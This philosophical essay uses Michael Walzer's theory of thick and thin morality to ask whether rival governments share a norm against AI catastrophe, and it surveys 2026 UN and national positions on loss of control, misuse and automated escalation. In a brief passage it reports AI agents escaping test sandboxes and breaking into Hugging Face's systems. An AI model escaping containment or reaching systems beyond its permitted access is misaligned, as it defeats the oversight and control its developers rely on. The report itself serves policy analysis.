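# Walzer's Reiteration Thesis and Rival Readings of a Shared Norm Against AI Catastrophe

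## Thick and thin morality, and the norm against AI catastrophe

Michael Walzer is an American political theorist known for his work on the ethics of war and the just distribution of social goods. In *Thick and Thin* (1994), he asked how people raised in very different moral traditions can still recognise the same wrong when they see it. He uses "thick" for the whole morality of a particular society and "thin" for the few demands that people across societies recognise in one another.

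Governments of very different kinds now describe AI as a possible danger to everyone. Walzer's distinction between thick and thin morality can help us ask whether they also share a moral rule, and what such a rule would be worth. His book is about justice, social criticism and nationalism after the fall of communism in Europe, so applying the distinction to AI is an inference from what he wrote.

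### What the two terms mean

Thick morality is the full moral outlook of a particular society, bound up with its history, language and institutions. Thin morality consists of the few moral demands that people from different societies recognise in one another. Walzer also calls them maximal and minimal morality.

Suppose a traveller in a foreign market sees a trader press a thumb on the scale while weighing out flour. The traveller can tell that this is cheating without knowing anything about the country, and the objection to it is part of thin morality. The traveller would need to learn a good deal about how people there live to judge whether a price is fair, whether a trader owes his cousins a discount, or whether charging interest on credit is a sin, which are questions of thick morality.

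Walzer starts from a 1989 television clip of people marching in Prague with signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". He knew little of their culture and had never lived through anything similar, yet he understood the signs at once and could have carried one. The marchers wanted leaders who did not lie to them and an end to arbitrary arrests and the privileges of the party elite. They were not defending a philosophical theory of truth or of fair shares. Later they would have to design a health care system and decide whether Czechs and Slovaks should stay in one state. Walzer expects that they would then look for what suited their own history and would not ask the rest of the world to agree.

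Walzer argues that thin moral meanings sit inside a thick morality, share its idiom, and appear on their own only in a crisis or a confrontation. He rejects the idea that people have two moralities, a small universal one for use abroad and a large local one for use at home. He also holds that morality is "thick from the beginning", and denies that societies start with a few universal rules and add local detail over time. In his account, what societies have in common comes from reiteration, in which different peoples repeatedly make morality, each in its own way, and arrive at similar but not identical rules. He had already set out this idea in his Oxford lectures, *Nation and Universe* (1989).

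Walzer observes that people press minimal demands with the most passion when someone denies them, whereas thick morality brings qualification, compromise and disagreement, so "thin" does not mean weak. He expects a written list of the minimum to consist mostly of prohibitions, and he suggests murder, deceit, torture, oppression and tyranny. The wording would still reflect the writers' culture. Americans and Europeans of his day would use the language of rights, which he assumes other peoples can translate into their own terms. *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin*, a Law & Liberty review of the new edition, reports that the 2019 afterword gives the rules of war as the best example of minimal morality. Walzer says everyone knows those rules, including the people who break them.

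### Geertz's term and Williams's

Walzer borrowed the word "thick" from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, whose essay on "thick description" opens *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973). Geertz took the phrase from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who imagined two boys rapidly contracting the lids of their right eyes. One has a twitch and the other is winking at a friend. A camera would record the same movement in both cases, and a report of that movement alone is a thin description. A thick description includes what the movement means under a code the boys share.

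Geertz's field notes contain a less clear-cut case. In the highlands of central Morocco in 1912, raiders robbed a Jewish trader named Cohen, who then went with a Berber sheikh to collect the compensation he was owed under local custom. The raiders' tribe agreed to pay five hundred sheep. The French, who had a fort nearby, heard him driving the animals home and did not believe his explanation. They accused him of spying for rebel Berbers, imprisoned him and took the sheep. The Berbers had all understood the rules under which he collected the debt, but the French found it suspicious that he was coming back from enemy territory with the sheep.

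Walzer applies "thick" to moral argument itself, whereas Geertz had called an observer's description thick or thin. Walzer explains in a note that he means the argument is "richly referential, culturally resonant", and tied to a local system of meanings, not that he is offering a thick description of it.

The philosopher Bernard Williams used the same pair of words for something else. A thick concept in his sense combines evaluation with description, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains. Someone who calls an act cruel or brave judges it and also describes something about it, while someone who calls it bad or right does little more than judge it. T. M. Scanlon's *Thickness and Theory* (2003) cites Williams's examples, including "coward", "lie" and "brutality", and his claim that such words guide action and that their correct use depends on how the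 world is.

A concept can be thick in Williams's sense and still belong to thin morality in Walzer's. "Brutality" is a thick concept for Williams because it has so much content. For Walzer, the rejection of brutality is typical of thin morality because almost any onlooker can recognise it, and he cites Isaiah's condemnation of those who grind the face of the poor. The two distinctions are closer for some other concepts. Some of Williams's thick concepts, such as "chaste", make sense only within a particular sexual morality, and Scanlon suggests that the content of thick concepts reflects the character of particular social worlds. Still, Williams sorted single concepts, while Walzer asked how much of a society's outlook someone has to share before a moral claim makes sense to them. Walzer's question is the relevant one for a rule that is supposed to hold between rival governments.

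### The survival norm and three routes to catastrophe

The survival norm is the rule that AI must not be allowed to destroy humanity. It is a prohibition, like the items on Walzer's list. It does not specify who must prevent that outcome or how much risk of it people may accept. It is also narrower than a norm against catastrophe in general, because an attack that killed a million people would be a catastrophe but would not destroy humanity.

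Governments discuss three main ways AI could lead to catastrophe: loss of control, the misuse of AI to make or use mass-casualty weapons, and war that automated decisions start or widen.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research found the term in California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but concluded that policymakers still lacked a shared understanding of what it means in practice.

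Bengio and colleagues judged from evidence published before December 2025 that AI systems then lacked the capabilities to pose this risk. Events in 2026 have made that judgement look dated, though they have not shown it to be wrong for the systems it covered. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached real outside systems during similar tests. The five-day escape shows that containment can fail at a leading company, but it was not loss of control in the full sense, which requires that people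 can no longer stop the system.

Misuse is a different problem because the AI system may do exactly what its user wants. The main worry is biological and chemical weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. Bengio and colleagues note that it is hard to assess how much protection the practical difficulty of obtaining and handling materials still provides. At a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons as an example of a narrow agreement that every country could support, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). At the same meeting, China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, called for firm action against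 the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal groups, as the Chinese financial news service Yicai reports in *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026).

War could lead to an AI catastrophe even if no machine disobeyed and no user was malicious. If two armed forces each automated part of their warning and response, one system might mistake an exercise for an attack and trigger a reply before any officer had looked at the evidence. Fu told the Council in November 2026 that AI and unmanned systems could help keep the peace but could also become "drivers of conflict escalation", in the words of People's Daily's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). In September he had urged states to avoid strategic miscalculation and arms races, and to ensure that humans always keep the final decision.

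The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, gave the Council a slightly different list. Xinhua reports that he named catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power. Concentration of power matters a great deal when comparing democratic with authoritarian rule, but it bears on the survival norm only indirectly because it concerns who would govern the survivors.

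Governments have recent reasons to take this seriously. Stanciuc notes that the Council's meeting on 23 September 2026, held after the summer's incidents, was its first to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that his government's AI Security Institute believes, but is not certain, that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. The institute finds "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

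### Democratic and authoritarian states

A state is democratic if its people can remove their rulers through free and competitive elections, and authoritarian if they cannot. This definition concerns only how rulers lose office, so it does not imply any particular policy on AI.

The September meeting showed how far similar governments can differ. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report from China's state news agency, gives the fullest account of the national positions. France's foreign minister wanted AI development to keep pace with people's ability to understand and control its risks, and he urged states to write common rules within the UN. His British counterpart argued that the large benefits of AI will come only once regulation is in place. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, in effect replied to both that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause.

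Other evidence also points to a wide gap between London and Washington. Burnham wants the G20 to sign a compact on AI in November 2027, with human control "at every level" of development. President Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports both statements and adds that the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

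China and Russia, both authoritarian by the definition above, emphasize different things. Fu called for better emergency response and mechanisms for cross-border cooperation, and he complained about exclusive "small circles" in technology that force countries to choose sides. 尚 and 谭 report that Russia's deputy ambassador put human control of AI first but wanted each state to decide on the controls for itself. Comparing "the democracies" with "the autocracies" would miss both of these splits.

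### The question in two steps

The first question is whether the survival norm is shared at all. For a norm to be shared in Walzer's sense, it must appear within separate moral traditions, so that people in one can recognise it in another. Agreement about the danger is not enough, because experts can agree on how an AI model might help someone make a pathogen while their states acknowledge no duty to prevent it. The expert panel that advised Bengio and colleagues included nominees from China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the European Union, among many others, but it gave only technical feedback, and the document does not claim to speak for any government. Even Walzer's own examples of shared norms have been questioned. The reviewer for Law & Liberty thinks he is too optimistic about universal agreement, since many cultures permit slavery or the vile treatment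 of conquered enemies.

Even if the norm is shared, that may not settle what it requires. Walzer notes that modern readers easily agree with the command in Deuteronomy to pursue justice because they supply their own understanding of the word "justice". If someone showed them in detail what the ancient writer meant by it, many would find it harder to agree. A thick reading is an interpretation of this kind, which fills in the terms of a shared norm from one society's or government's own values and institutions. Britain and Russia both say that humans must control AI, but Burnham is asking other governments to accept common commitments, while Russia wants to leave the controls to each state. Two governments could therefore sincerely accept the survival norm and still disagree about whether it obliges either of them to let the other inspect its laboratories.

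## How recurring rules make up a thin morality in Walzer's account

Walzer holds that peoples can share a moral rule without having agreed to it together or derived it from a common principle. Each may have reached it in its own way. He explained how this happens in *Nation and Universe*, two lectures he gave in May 1989, some months before the Prague march, and he reused much of the argument in *Thick and Thin*.

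### Two kinds of universalism

In the lectures, Walzer placed himself among the universalists and argued that there are two kinds of universalism. The familiar kind, covering-law universalism, holds that one set of moral principles is correct for everyone everywhere. Walzer models it on monotheism, in which one God means one law, one justice and one right understanding of the good life. He finds it in Isaiah's image of Israel as a light to the nations, in Christian missions, in Kipling's verses on the British Empire and in Marx's view of history. On each of these views, one people or class already has the truth and everyone else will eventually accept it. Until they do, their own history counts for little. Walzer says this universalism can be recognized by the confidence it gives to those who hold it.

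Walzer finds the other kind, reiterative universalism, in a few verses of the Hebrew Bible. The prophet Amos has God ask the Israelites whether they are any different to him from the Ethiopians, and whether he did not bring Israel out of Egypt, as well as the Philistines from Caphtor and the Syrians from Kir. Amos meant to rebuke Israel's pride, but Walzer also infers that each people had its own liberation, rather than sharing in a single exodus on behalf of all mankind. The same God brought about each one, presumably because he hates oppression wherever he finds it. But there is no reason to think that the Philistines' liberation ended in a covenant like Israel's, or that they ought to have lived by Israel's laws afterwards.

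The exodus from Egypt can support either kind of universalism. A covering-law reader treats it as the turning point of one human history, as if everyone had a representative at the Red Sea. A reiterative reader treats it as an example that other peoples can repeat, but they must do so in their own way for the experience to belong to them.

"Oppression is always wrong" also sounds like a covering law, and Walzer admits that reiterative universalism can always take that form. But he thinks such laws are unusual because people learn them by meeting others who have suffered differently. People who learn them this way tend to respect the differences and to be less sure of themselves. Walzer also admits that someone struck by how varied human lives are may decide that other people's bondage is no concern of theirs.

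Self-determination shows why Walzer thinks covering laws are not enough. Suppose everyone accepted that each people has a right to decide how it will live. That rule would settle who decides but not what they should decide, and if further rules settled that too, the right would be worth nothing. Walzer says that a law of this sort "quickly runs out". Outsiders can still criticise what a people chooses, but they may use force only when the choice injures or threatens their own lives and liberties or those of other innocent people. This exception could be broad where one country's decisions endanger another's population.

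### Moral occasions

People make their own moralities, but not "any which way", as Walzer puts it. They make them in response to recurring experiences, which he calls moral occasions. He names oppression, vulnerability and fear, and the exercise of power, which runs through all of them. A person at someone else's mercy has to give others a reason to help, and a person with power has to explain why he should have it. Both must make their case with the materials their society already has, such as its law, its religion or the stories it tells about its past. Because societies face similar occasions with different materials, their answers resemble one another but are not identical.

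Walzer's example is the verse in Exodus in which the Israelites cry out because of their bondage. To complain of bondage, they needed some idea of what a free life might be like, and once a society has such an idea, anyone in it can claim that life. Walzer says we can be sure that the Philistines and the Syrians cried out too, with different themes and in a different idiom. But he has no Philistine text to support this. His only source is a prophet of Israel, so the story illustrates what reiteration would look like but is poor evidence that it happened.

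*Maximalism and The Social Critic*, the third chapter of *Thick and Thin*, offers better evidence. Walzer notes that in the earliest inscriptions, the kings of Egypt, Babylonia and Assyria proclaimed that they saw justice done, sustained the poor, and protected widows and orphans. He lists several possible motives, from cynicism to ritual, and says it doesn't matter which is right. Once a pharaoh makes this promise, any brave scribe can use it as a standard for listing the injustices the pharaoh condones. Medieval lords took the same risk when they justified their rank by their service to the ranks below. These cases support a claim in the lectures that no morality can serve the interests of oppressors alone.

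The three kingdoms were in contact and may have copied one another's formulas. Walzer's account allows for this. He compares moral makers to writers who borrow a plot to strengthen their own work, and adds that the borrower may learn something the lender never meant to teach. On his account, a recurring rule need not have several independent origins, but each people must have worked it into its own morality.

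Respect is Walzer's fullest example. Some people who are humiliated by conquest, slavery or ostracism argue that they deserve better, drawing on the morality they already have. Many such arguments in many places produce separate ideas of honour, dignity, worth, standing, recognition and esteem rather than a single idea of respect. These may all be the same under a sufficiently abstract description, but they are very different in everyday life. A disgraced officer who wants his honour back might demand a duel, while a freed slave who wants standing might demand to testify in court.

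Walzer regards the principle that all human beings are entitled to equal respect and concern as the strongest contemporary candidate for a covering law, but he thinks it runs into trouble because people have different ideas of how they should be treated. Nobody can treat everyone in accordance with all of these ideas, and he doubts that anyone could apply even one of them equally to everyone. In practice the duty falls on people in particular roles, above all state officials dealing with their own citizens. The general rule that remains is to treat people according to their own ideas of how others should treat them. Because some people are arrogant and others have low self-esteem, he offers a second version, which is to treat people according to the ideal standards of their way of life.

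Outsiders can still judge whether people follow the rule. A visitor to another country may find the way parents there show concern for their children strange, but can still tell concern from neglect. Walzer says much the same of states, citing the British officials responsible for Irish peasants in the famine years of 1845–49, who he says were plainly not making the moral effort, whatever they said.

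Walzer opens the second lecture with an analogy in which a hundred architects from different times and places each design the same sort of building, perhaps a home, a temple or a school. They all want to get it right, but none is trying to design the one perfect building that would make every later design unnecessary. In principle they could all succeed with radically different buildings, because they have different ideas of living, praying and studying. But because they are all building for human beings, some features will appear in every design, and theories about those features give critics one way to find fault with a particular building. Thin morality corresponds to these common features. No architect starts from a plan that shows only them, and a building with nothing else would make a poor home.

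### Joining the march in Prague

*Thick and Thin* discusses a real case, in which the Czech words on the signs had associations in Prague that Walzer could not follow, but he had some sense of what tyranny was and why it was wrong. He says that without such a common understanding, "access would fail". In ordinary times, the meaning of a word like "justice" depends on its speakers' other beliefs, such as those about their history or what work deserves. When people confront a tyrant, the word loses many of those extra meanings, and people far away can understand it. Walzer defines minimal morality as the sum of such recognitions. Thin morality in this sense consists of what people recognise in one another's complaints, and a written list of rules is only a later attempt to record it.

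Walzer says that the onlookers recognised the occasion because they too remembered tyranny or had heard stories about it. They joined the people of Prague in imagination, rather than endorsing "truth" and "justice" as abstract propositions. But as they did so, they gave the two words further meanings of their own, and he writes that "we have in fact our own parade".

The dissidents and their Western sympathisers could have very different politics. In *Maximalism and The Social Critic*, Walzer recalls that the primary critics of communism in eastern Europe were themselves communists, who demanded that their rulers deliver the freedom, equality and democratic government they professed. Western sympathisers felt instant solidarity with them against the tyranny, but many could not have endorsed the full programme of the earliest dissidents, which was communist and even Leninist. Many dissidents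 later moved towards liberal democracy, but only after concluding that reform from within was extremely unlikely.

Prague was also an easy case because, as Walzer concedes, it was culturally close to him. He asks the reader to imagine a march for truth and justice in Rangoon or Beijing instead, but he does not work through that harder case. The example therefore shows that an American watching the television news can recognize what marchers in Prague meant, but it is weaker evidence for recognition across greater cultural distances.

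Walzer also does not want all such marches to become one. He lists the exodus, Muhammad's flight from Mecca, the Boer trek and the Long March of the Chinese communists, among others, and sees nothing to gain from merging them into a single grand parade, because the value of each march lies mainly in the experience of the people on it. He borrows the novelist Milan Kundera's label "leftist kitsch" for the belief that good-hearted people can march in only one direction. He says that humanity, unlike a society, has members but no memory, and so no festivals or shared customs of its own.

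The setting also helps explain the passion Walzer sees in minimal demands. People usually make these demands when they have the most to lose. They also face a common opponent, which they no longer have when they argue about taxes or schools.

### Why the minimum is mostly negative

The second of the 1989 lectures helps explain why Walzer expects the minimum to consist mostly of prohibitions. He argues that evil is more uniform than good. People develop many versions of the good life and write at length about them, but they hardly ever write a theory of the bad life. Those who do wrong usually pretend, to others or to themselves, that they are doing good, so they have no doctrine of wrongdoing to refine. Walzer grants that cruelty can be imaginative, but he thinks the imagination goes into practicing cruelty rather than theorizing about it.

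Walzer says that immorality commonly takes one form, rather than a different form opposed to each version of the good life. It denies other people what he calls the rights of reiteration: the right to act autonomously and the right to form attachments according to their own understanding of the good life. Immorality becomes evil when the denial is wilful and violent and turns its victims into beings "less than human". Conquest and enslavement do this whatever the victims' own morality is. This suggests why observers with very different ideas of a good life can recognize the same acts as wrong. For example, Isaiah's readers can be certain that grinding the face of the poor is unjust and still disagree about what justice for the poor would involve.

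This argument also eases a difficulty in the theory. In the first lecture Walzer denies that all moralities share a single core set of principles, and he finds instead several overlapping sets with a family resemblance. He applies this to justice as well as to love and friendship, disagreeing with the philosopher Stuart Hampshire, who had wanted reason to set common standards of justice while custom governed family life. But relatives can look alike without all sharing any one feature, so if moralities resemble one another only in that way, no rule may appear in all of them. Yet in 1994 Walzer offered his list of prohibitions as standards for all societies, which requires more than a resemblance.

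The two positions are compatible if the overlap is much greater for wrongs than for goods. Walzer suggests this when he discusses a passage in Jeremiah where God judges each nation separately. He considers that God might have a different set of forbidden acts for each nation, with a good deal of overlap between the sets, or that there might be a single set for all nations, determined by the overlap, but still many sets of goods. He does not choose between these possibilities there, but the 1994 list fits the second better.

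### From a common core to "thick from the beginning"

Walzer had earlier described the relation between shared and local rules differently. In *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, lectures given at Harvard and published as a book in 1987, Walzer (1985) described "a kind of minimal and universal moral code" of prohibitions on murder, deception, betrayal and gross cruelty. The code provided a framework for any possible moral life, but each society had to fill in the details before anyone could live by it. He did not think a society could simply deduce the details, because nobody has a definition of murder or betrayal that precedes the meanings societies give to the words. Different societies would therefore elaborate the code in different ways.

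In 1994 he cited those pages and called the image misleading. He still preferred "elaboration" to the philosophers' usual talk of adapting principles to circumstances, because it suggested a freer and more creative process. But he now rejected the implication of both descriptions that people everywhere begin with the same few ideas and develop them, so that moralities "start thin, as it were, and thicken with age". Richard Rorty, in a 1999 passage that New Books Network's *Michael Walzer, "The Struggle for a Decent Politics"* reproduces, took the point to be that a society's customs are not "accidental accretions around a common core" of universal moral reason.

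Walzer's view changed more gradually than the dates of the two books suggest. At Harvard he had already described the shared prohibitions as the work of many people talking over many years, with much trial and error, and had quoted David Hume on how the ban on theft "arises gradually". At Oxford in 1989 he rejected the idea of a common core. In 1994 he added an explicit correction.

Walzer offers little history to support this chronology. He says that the idea of justice appears, so far as he can tell, in every human society, along with institutions meant to carry it out. That is evidence of recurrence, but it does not show what the earliest moralities were like, and nobody has a record of those. The thesis depends only on the weaker claim that no one lives by the minimum alone, which Walzer had already accepted in 1985, when he called the code only a framework.

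Whether the thin or the thick morality comes first matters in practice when people disagree about what a shared rule means. In Walzer's 1987 account, each society elaborates a code that all of them have, so two societies in dispute can appeal to that code, even if they interpret it differently. In his 1994 account, people abstract the thin rule from several thick moralities, so there is no original code to consult. A Czech and an American who disagree about justice can appeal only to Czech and American ideas of justice, including whatever those ideas still have in common. By extension, though Walzer does not take this step, two governments that read a rule about AI differently could not settle the matter by appealing to a purer version of the rule.

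### Why there is no moral Esperanto

If thin morality exists only inside thick moralities, it is hard to see how anyone could write it down in neutral terms. Walzer compares philosophers' usual ambition to do so to Minimal Art, the work of a group of American painters in the 1960s who wanted an "objective and unexpressive" art. A moral rule of that kind would belong to everyone because it would serve no particular interest and show no trace of its origin. Philosophers who think they have found such rules hope to build on them a complete code, which Walzer calls a moral Esperanto.

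Walzer thinks a written statement of minimal morality will be closer to some moralities than to others. He compares it to Esperanto, which was invented to belong to no nation but is much closer to the European languages than to any others. He makes a similar complaint about Jürgen Habermas, who looked for the minimum in the rules of fair discussion. Walzer thinks those rules contain rather more than a minimum.

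Walzer had used the comparison in 1985 for a different purpose. He imagined travellers from different moral cultures who meet in outer space and have to cooperate. They lose all knowledge of their own values and speak an artificial language, "a more perfect Esperanto", that draws equally on all their languages. He called the story a caricature and aimed it at followers of John Rawls, who had asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Walzer was willing to assume that the travellers would agree on principles and that these would properly govern their stay, but he could not see why they should take the principles home. He compared the principles to a hotel, which the travellers would have no duty to live in just because they had helped to design it. A hotel room suits a traveller, and refugees and exiles badly need one, but they usually want a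 new home.

In 1985 Walzer allowed for the sake of argument that a neutral code might exist, but denied that it would bind anyone at home. His objection in the 1989 lectures was political. He suggested that a universal state might speak Esperanto and live by "an Esperanto-like code", but that weaker nations would more plausibly expect the stronger ones to impose their own. By 1994 he thought such a code was "probably impossible" to produce.

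Walzer thought people could still try to state the minimum. They can list the occasions on which they have joined other people's marches, at home and abroad, and work out what their responses had in common, provided they accept that the result expresses their own thick morality. *Formulating a Minimalist Morality for a New Planetary Order* (Ames, Lim and Yang, 2025) collects attempts to state a minimum from Confucian, Buddhist, Islamic, Ubuntu and other traditions, with the stated aim of moving beyond liberal thinking about a minimal ethic. Walzer's chapter, "The Moral Minimum", appears in the part headed "Liberal Formulations of a Minimalist Morality". That label is consistent with his view that any statement of the minimum expresses the thick morality of the person making it.

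Some of Walzer's readers expect more from thin morality than he does. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Tianxia III Conference Report*, his book inspired a conference on tianxia, a classical Chinese term for the whole world. Scholars there looked for a shared morality that could supply the solidarity "needed to bring the world's people together". Walzer claims only a limited solidarity for thin morality, in which people march together for a while and then return to their own parades, though he calls it important and heartening.

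### What the thesis does and does not assert

The thesis makes four main claims:

- Similar rules recur in different moralities because people face similar occasions, and they recur with local differences.
- People can recognise these rules from where they stand. They learn case by case, through encounters with others, and need no viewpoint outside every tradition.
- The minimum gives grounds for criticism. A regime that violates it is deficient, and so is a morality whose followers cannot respond to other people's pain and oppression.
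- Every statement of the minimum is an interpretation. People can abstract a code from the overlap, something like the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's "minimum natural law", but no version of it will be the single correct one.

Readers sometimes take it to imply more than this, and several stronger claims are not part of it:

- **That everyone agrees.** Walzer wrote in 1985 that the prohibitions were "almost universal", and he put in the "almost" to protect himself against the odd anthropological example. In 1994 he said that "(almost) everyone" acknowledged the values of the Prague marchers.
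- **That all moralities are equally good.** A morality can fail to meet its occasion. Walzer's example is a nation that throws off an empire, declares its own traditions superior and then oppresses the smaller nations near it. Its answer to oppression has produced more oppression.
- **That the theory is neutral between all outlooks.** Walzer objects to ranking cultures, then notices that he has himself given a low rank to nations that insist on ranking. He accepts this and defends it as a very limited ranking, whose purpose is to protect the rest.
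- **That outsiders may appeal only to the minimum.** When Walzer criticises tyranny he is likely to defend social democracy, knowing that only some of what he says will find an echo in Prague. He sees no philosophical reason to hold the rest back, though there may be political or prudential ones.
- **That the minimum tells a society how to live.** It does not require democracy everywhere, for instance, although it does forbid brutal repression. Once the minimum is in place, he says, "the rest is free".
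- **That an organisation acting on the minimum may go on to enforce a complete morality.** Walzer thinks Amnesty International does useful work with a moral minimum adopted for a specific purpose. If its members tried to impose a full set of principles on every culture, he says, they would become one more missionary movement, like the medieval Church or the Comintern, the Soviet-led association of communist parties.

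## Whether recurrence can do without a foundation

A foundation for morality is a premise that justifies moral rules without relying on any particular tradition. Walzer does not offer one. He describes how similar rules keep appearing, and he thinks this account implies moral limits. Some critics suspect that he relies on an unacknowledged foundation, while others think he has none and needs one. *Principles and Political Order* (Haddock, Roberts and Sutch 2006) reprints his 1989 lectures alongside ten chapters by other theorists. Haddock, Roberts and Sutch note that few of the contributors were "entirely comfortable" with his view, in which even reason provides no absolute standard.

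### The warrant for reiteration

Walzer holds that every people is entitled to make its own morality. He calls this entitlement the warrant for reiteration. It invites an obvious objection:

1. Every people may make its own morality, and other peoples must respect that.
2. This holds for all peoples, including those whose own traditions deny it.
3. A principle that holds for everyone, whatever their tradition, is a covering law.
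4. Reiterative universalism therefore depends on a covering law.

Walzer accepts most of this. He says that the warrant "is itself universal", and he ends the second lecture by warning that nobody could force all nations into one regime without violating "the most important of the covering laws". But he replies that the warrant need not exist before anyone makes a morality. When a people claims the right to shape its own way of life, it gives later peoples grounds for the same claim, and by meeting them it learns that it has no special standing. Walzer cites the philosopher Martin Buber, a Zionist, who in 1929 answered fellow Zionists who dismissed Arab nationalism as artificial. Buber said they knew that their own national movement was real, and asked why they should assume that the Arabs' was not.

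Buber's reply works against people who claim a right but give no reason for refusing it to others. Imperialists usually did give a reason, saying that the peoples they ruled were too ignorant or passive to shape their own lives yet. Walzer answers that subject peoples prove this false whenever they resist, as Indians did in 1857. But resistance proves only that people can shape their own lives. To conclude that others ought to let them, Walzer needs the further premise that human beings deserve respect as makers of morality. He applies that premise to empires whose own doctrines denied it, so he cannot have got it simply by finding it in every tradition.

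The premise is also hard to limit. Walzer warns that a theory of justice that starts from equal respect for all agents has "no clear stopping point" before a complete description of a just society, which would leave those agents very little to decide. His own premise carries the same risk, because he uses it to protect peoples from empires and a critic can use it to protect individuals from their own people. The political theorist Judith Shklar, whom Haddock cites, objected that Walzer "treats self-determination as analogous to personal autonomy", although a group that wins the right to govern itself may treat its own minorities badly. Walzer says that individuals also have a claim to lives of their own, but the lectures contain no rule for cases where a people's way of life denies some members that claim.

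So Walzer cannot claim to do without covering laws, but he can still claim to need very few. He gives a good reason for wanting few, which is that a universalist theory may prohibit conquest but undermine that prohibition with its other laws. Marxist-Leninists, for example, upheld national self-determination but defended revolutionary wars against nations that resisted the advance of history.

Critics disagree about whether even this much universalism fits the rest of Walzer's theory. Gregory, in *The Moral Ontology of Walzerian Social Criticism*, finds in Walzer's work a tacit liberal idea of the self that clashes with his rejection of philosophy. Gregory thinks a better account of the self could remove the clash. Hoover, in *Reconstructing human rights*, objects from the opposite side that Walzer relies on moral ideals that keep him from fully recognising how deep pluralism goes.

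### Slavery recurs too

Bad practices recur as well as good ones, which makes trouble for anyone who treats recurrence as a source of authority:

1. If recurrence gave a rule its authority, every widely recurring rule would have authority.
2. Rules that permit slavery and subordinate women have recurred very widely.
3. Those rules have no moral authority.
4. Something other than recurrence must therefore pick out the rules that do.

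Roman lawyers ran into this problem. Haddock discusses Justinian's *Institutes*, a legal textbook that distinguishes the law of nations, which all peoples use, from the law of nature. Lawyers could treat the two as the same for most practical purposes, but slavery was an exception. It had flourished in all communities "as occasion and the necessities of human life required", yet it was contrary to the law of nature, under which everyone was born free. The lawyers could not have learned that slavery was contrary to natural law by surveying what nations did.

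Walzer himself says that immorality recurs. His point that wrongdoers have no theory of wrongdoing does not help, because slaveholders had theories of why slavery was right. He concedes that people always justify evil in moral terms, and he calls this the central problem of moral creativity.

Walzer does, however, have a test, by which a morality is inadequate insofar as it reproduces the occasion that gave rise to it instead of resolving it. He uses it to criticise liberated nations that oppress their neighbours. A ban on murder passes because it reduces the fear that gave rise to it. The test also works for slavery, though he does not apply it there. Being at someone else's mercy is a moral occasion, and a code that lets one person own another makes that condition permanent.

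The subordination of women is a harder case because people can disagree about what the occasion is. A defender of a law that puts wives under their husbands' authority may say that it responds to women's vulnerability by giving them a protector. A wife who has no property and no way to leave may say that the same law makes her vulnerable. The test gives no result until someone decides whose description to accept. Walzer could reply that such codes usually include a promise to women, such as honour or care, and that women can hold men to it. That would show that a cruel husband does wrong, but not why a husband's authority over his wife is wrong even when he treats her kindly.

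Haddock makes a more basic objection, that Walzer describes how arguments arise within cultures without saying whether they are any good, which turns the social critic into a social commentator. Ideas of childhood, for example, vary so much between societies that Haddock thinks Walzer has no robust way to talk about children's rights, even though Walzer's readers may find it unacceptable that some children live in virtual slavery.

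This is too harsh, since the test of adequacy does condemn some moralities. But the test depends on the assumptions that oppression should be resolved and that the oppressed have a say in whether a rule has resolved it. Walzer needs both assumptions to tell good recurring rules from bad ones, so he cannot derive the assumptions from recurrence. Recurrence can still serve as evidence. If masters in many societies approved of slavery but their slaves protested, then the rule allowing slavery never had the assent of everyone who lived under it, however many societies adopted it.

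### Nussbaum's shared spheres of experience

If everyone faces the same moral occasions, those occasions may be the foundation that Walzer claims not to need. Two years before his lectures, Martha Nussbaum (1987) used a similar idea in *Non-Relative Virtues* to defend a universal ethics. She was answering philosophers who thought an ethics of virtue had to be local, and an endnote lists Walzer's work alongside theirs.

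Nussbaum takes her method from Aristotle. He picks out a sphere of life in which nearly everyone has to act somehow, and he uses a virtue's name to mean acting well there, whatever that turns out to be. Everyone faces death, so everyone handles the fear of it well or badly, and "courage" means handling it well. Likewise, "moderation" means handling bodily appetites well, and "justice" means distributing limited resources well. Nobody can opt out of these spheres, so no society can say that a virtue has no place in its way of life.

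She compares this to the naming of thunder. People heard a noise in the clouds and named it before they knew what it was. Those who said that Zeus made the noise and those who gave a scientific explanation were disagreeing about the same thing, and one side was right. If virtue works like this, different societies' ideas of courage or justice are rival answers to the same question, and people can compare them. Aristotle did so when he called a homicide law in the city of Cyme stupid. Under that law, a defendant was automatically guilty if the prosecutor could produce enough of his own relatives as witnesses.

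Nussbaum calls her first, almost empty definition of each virtue "thin", but she uses the word differently from Walzer. Her thin definition of courage amounts to only a question, while Walzer's thin morality consists of answers that people already share.

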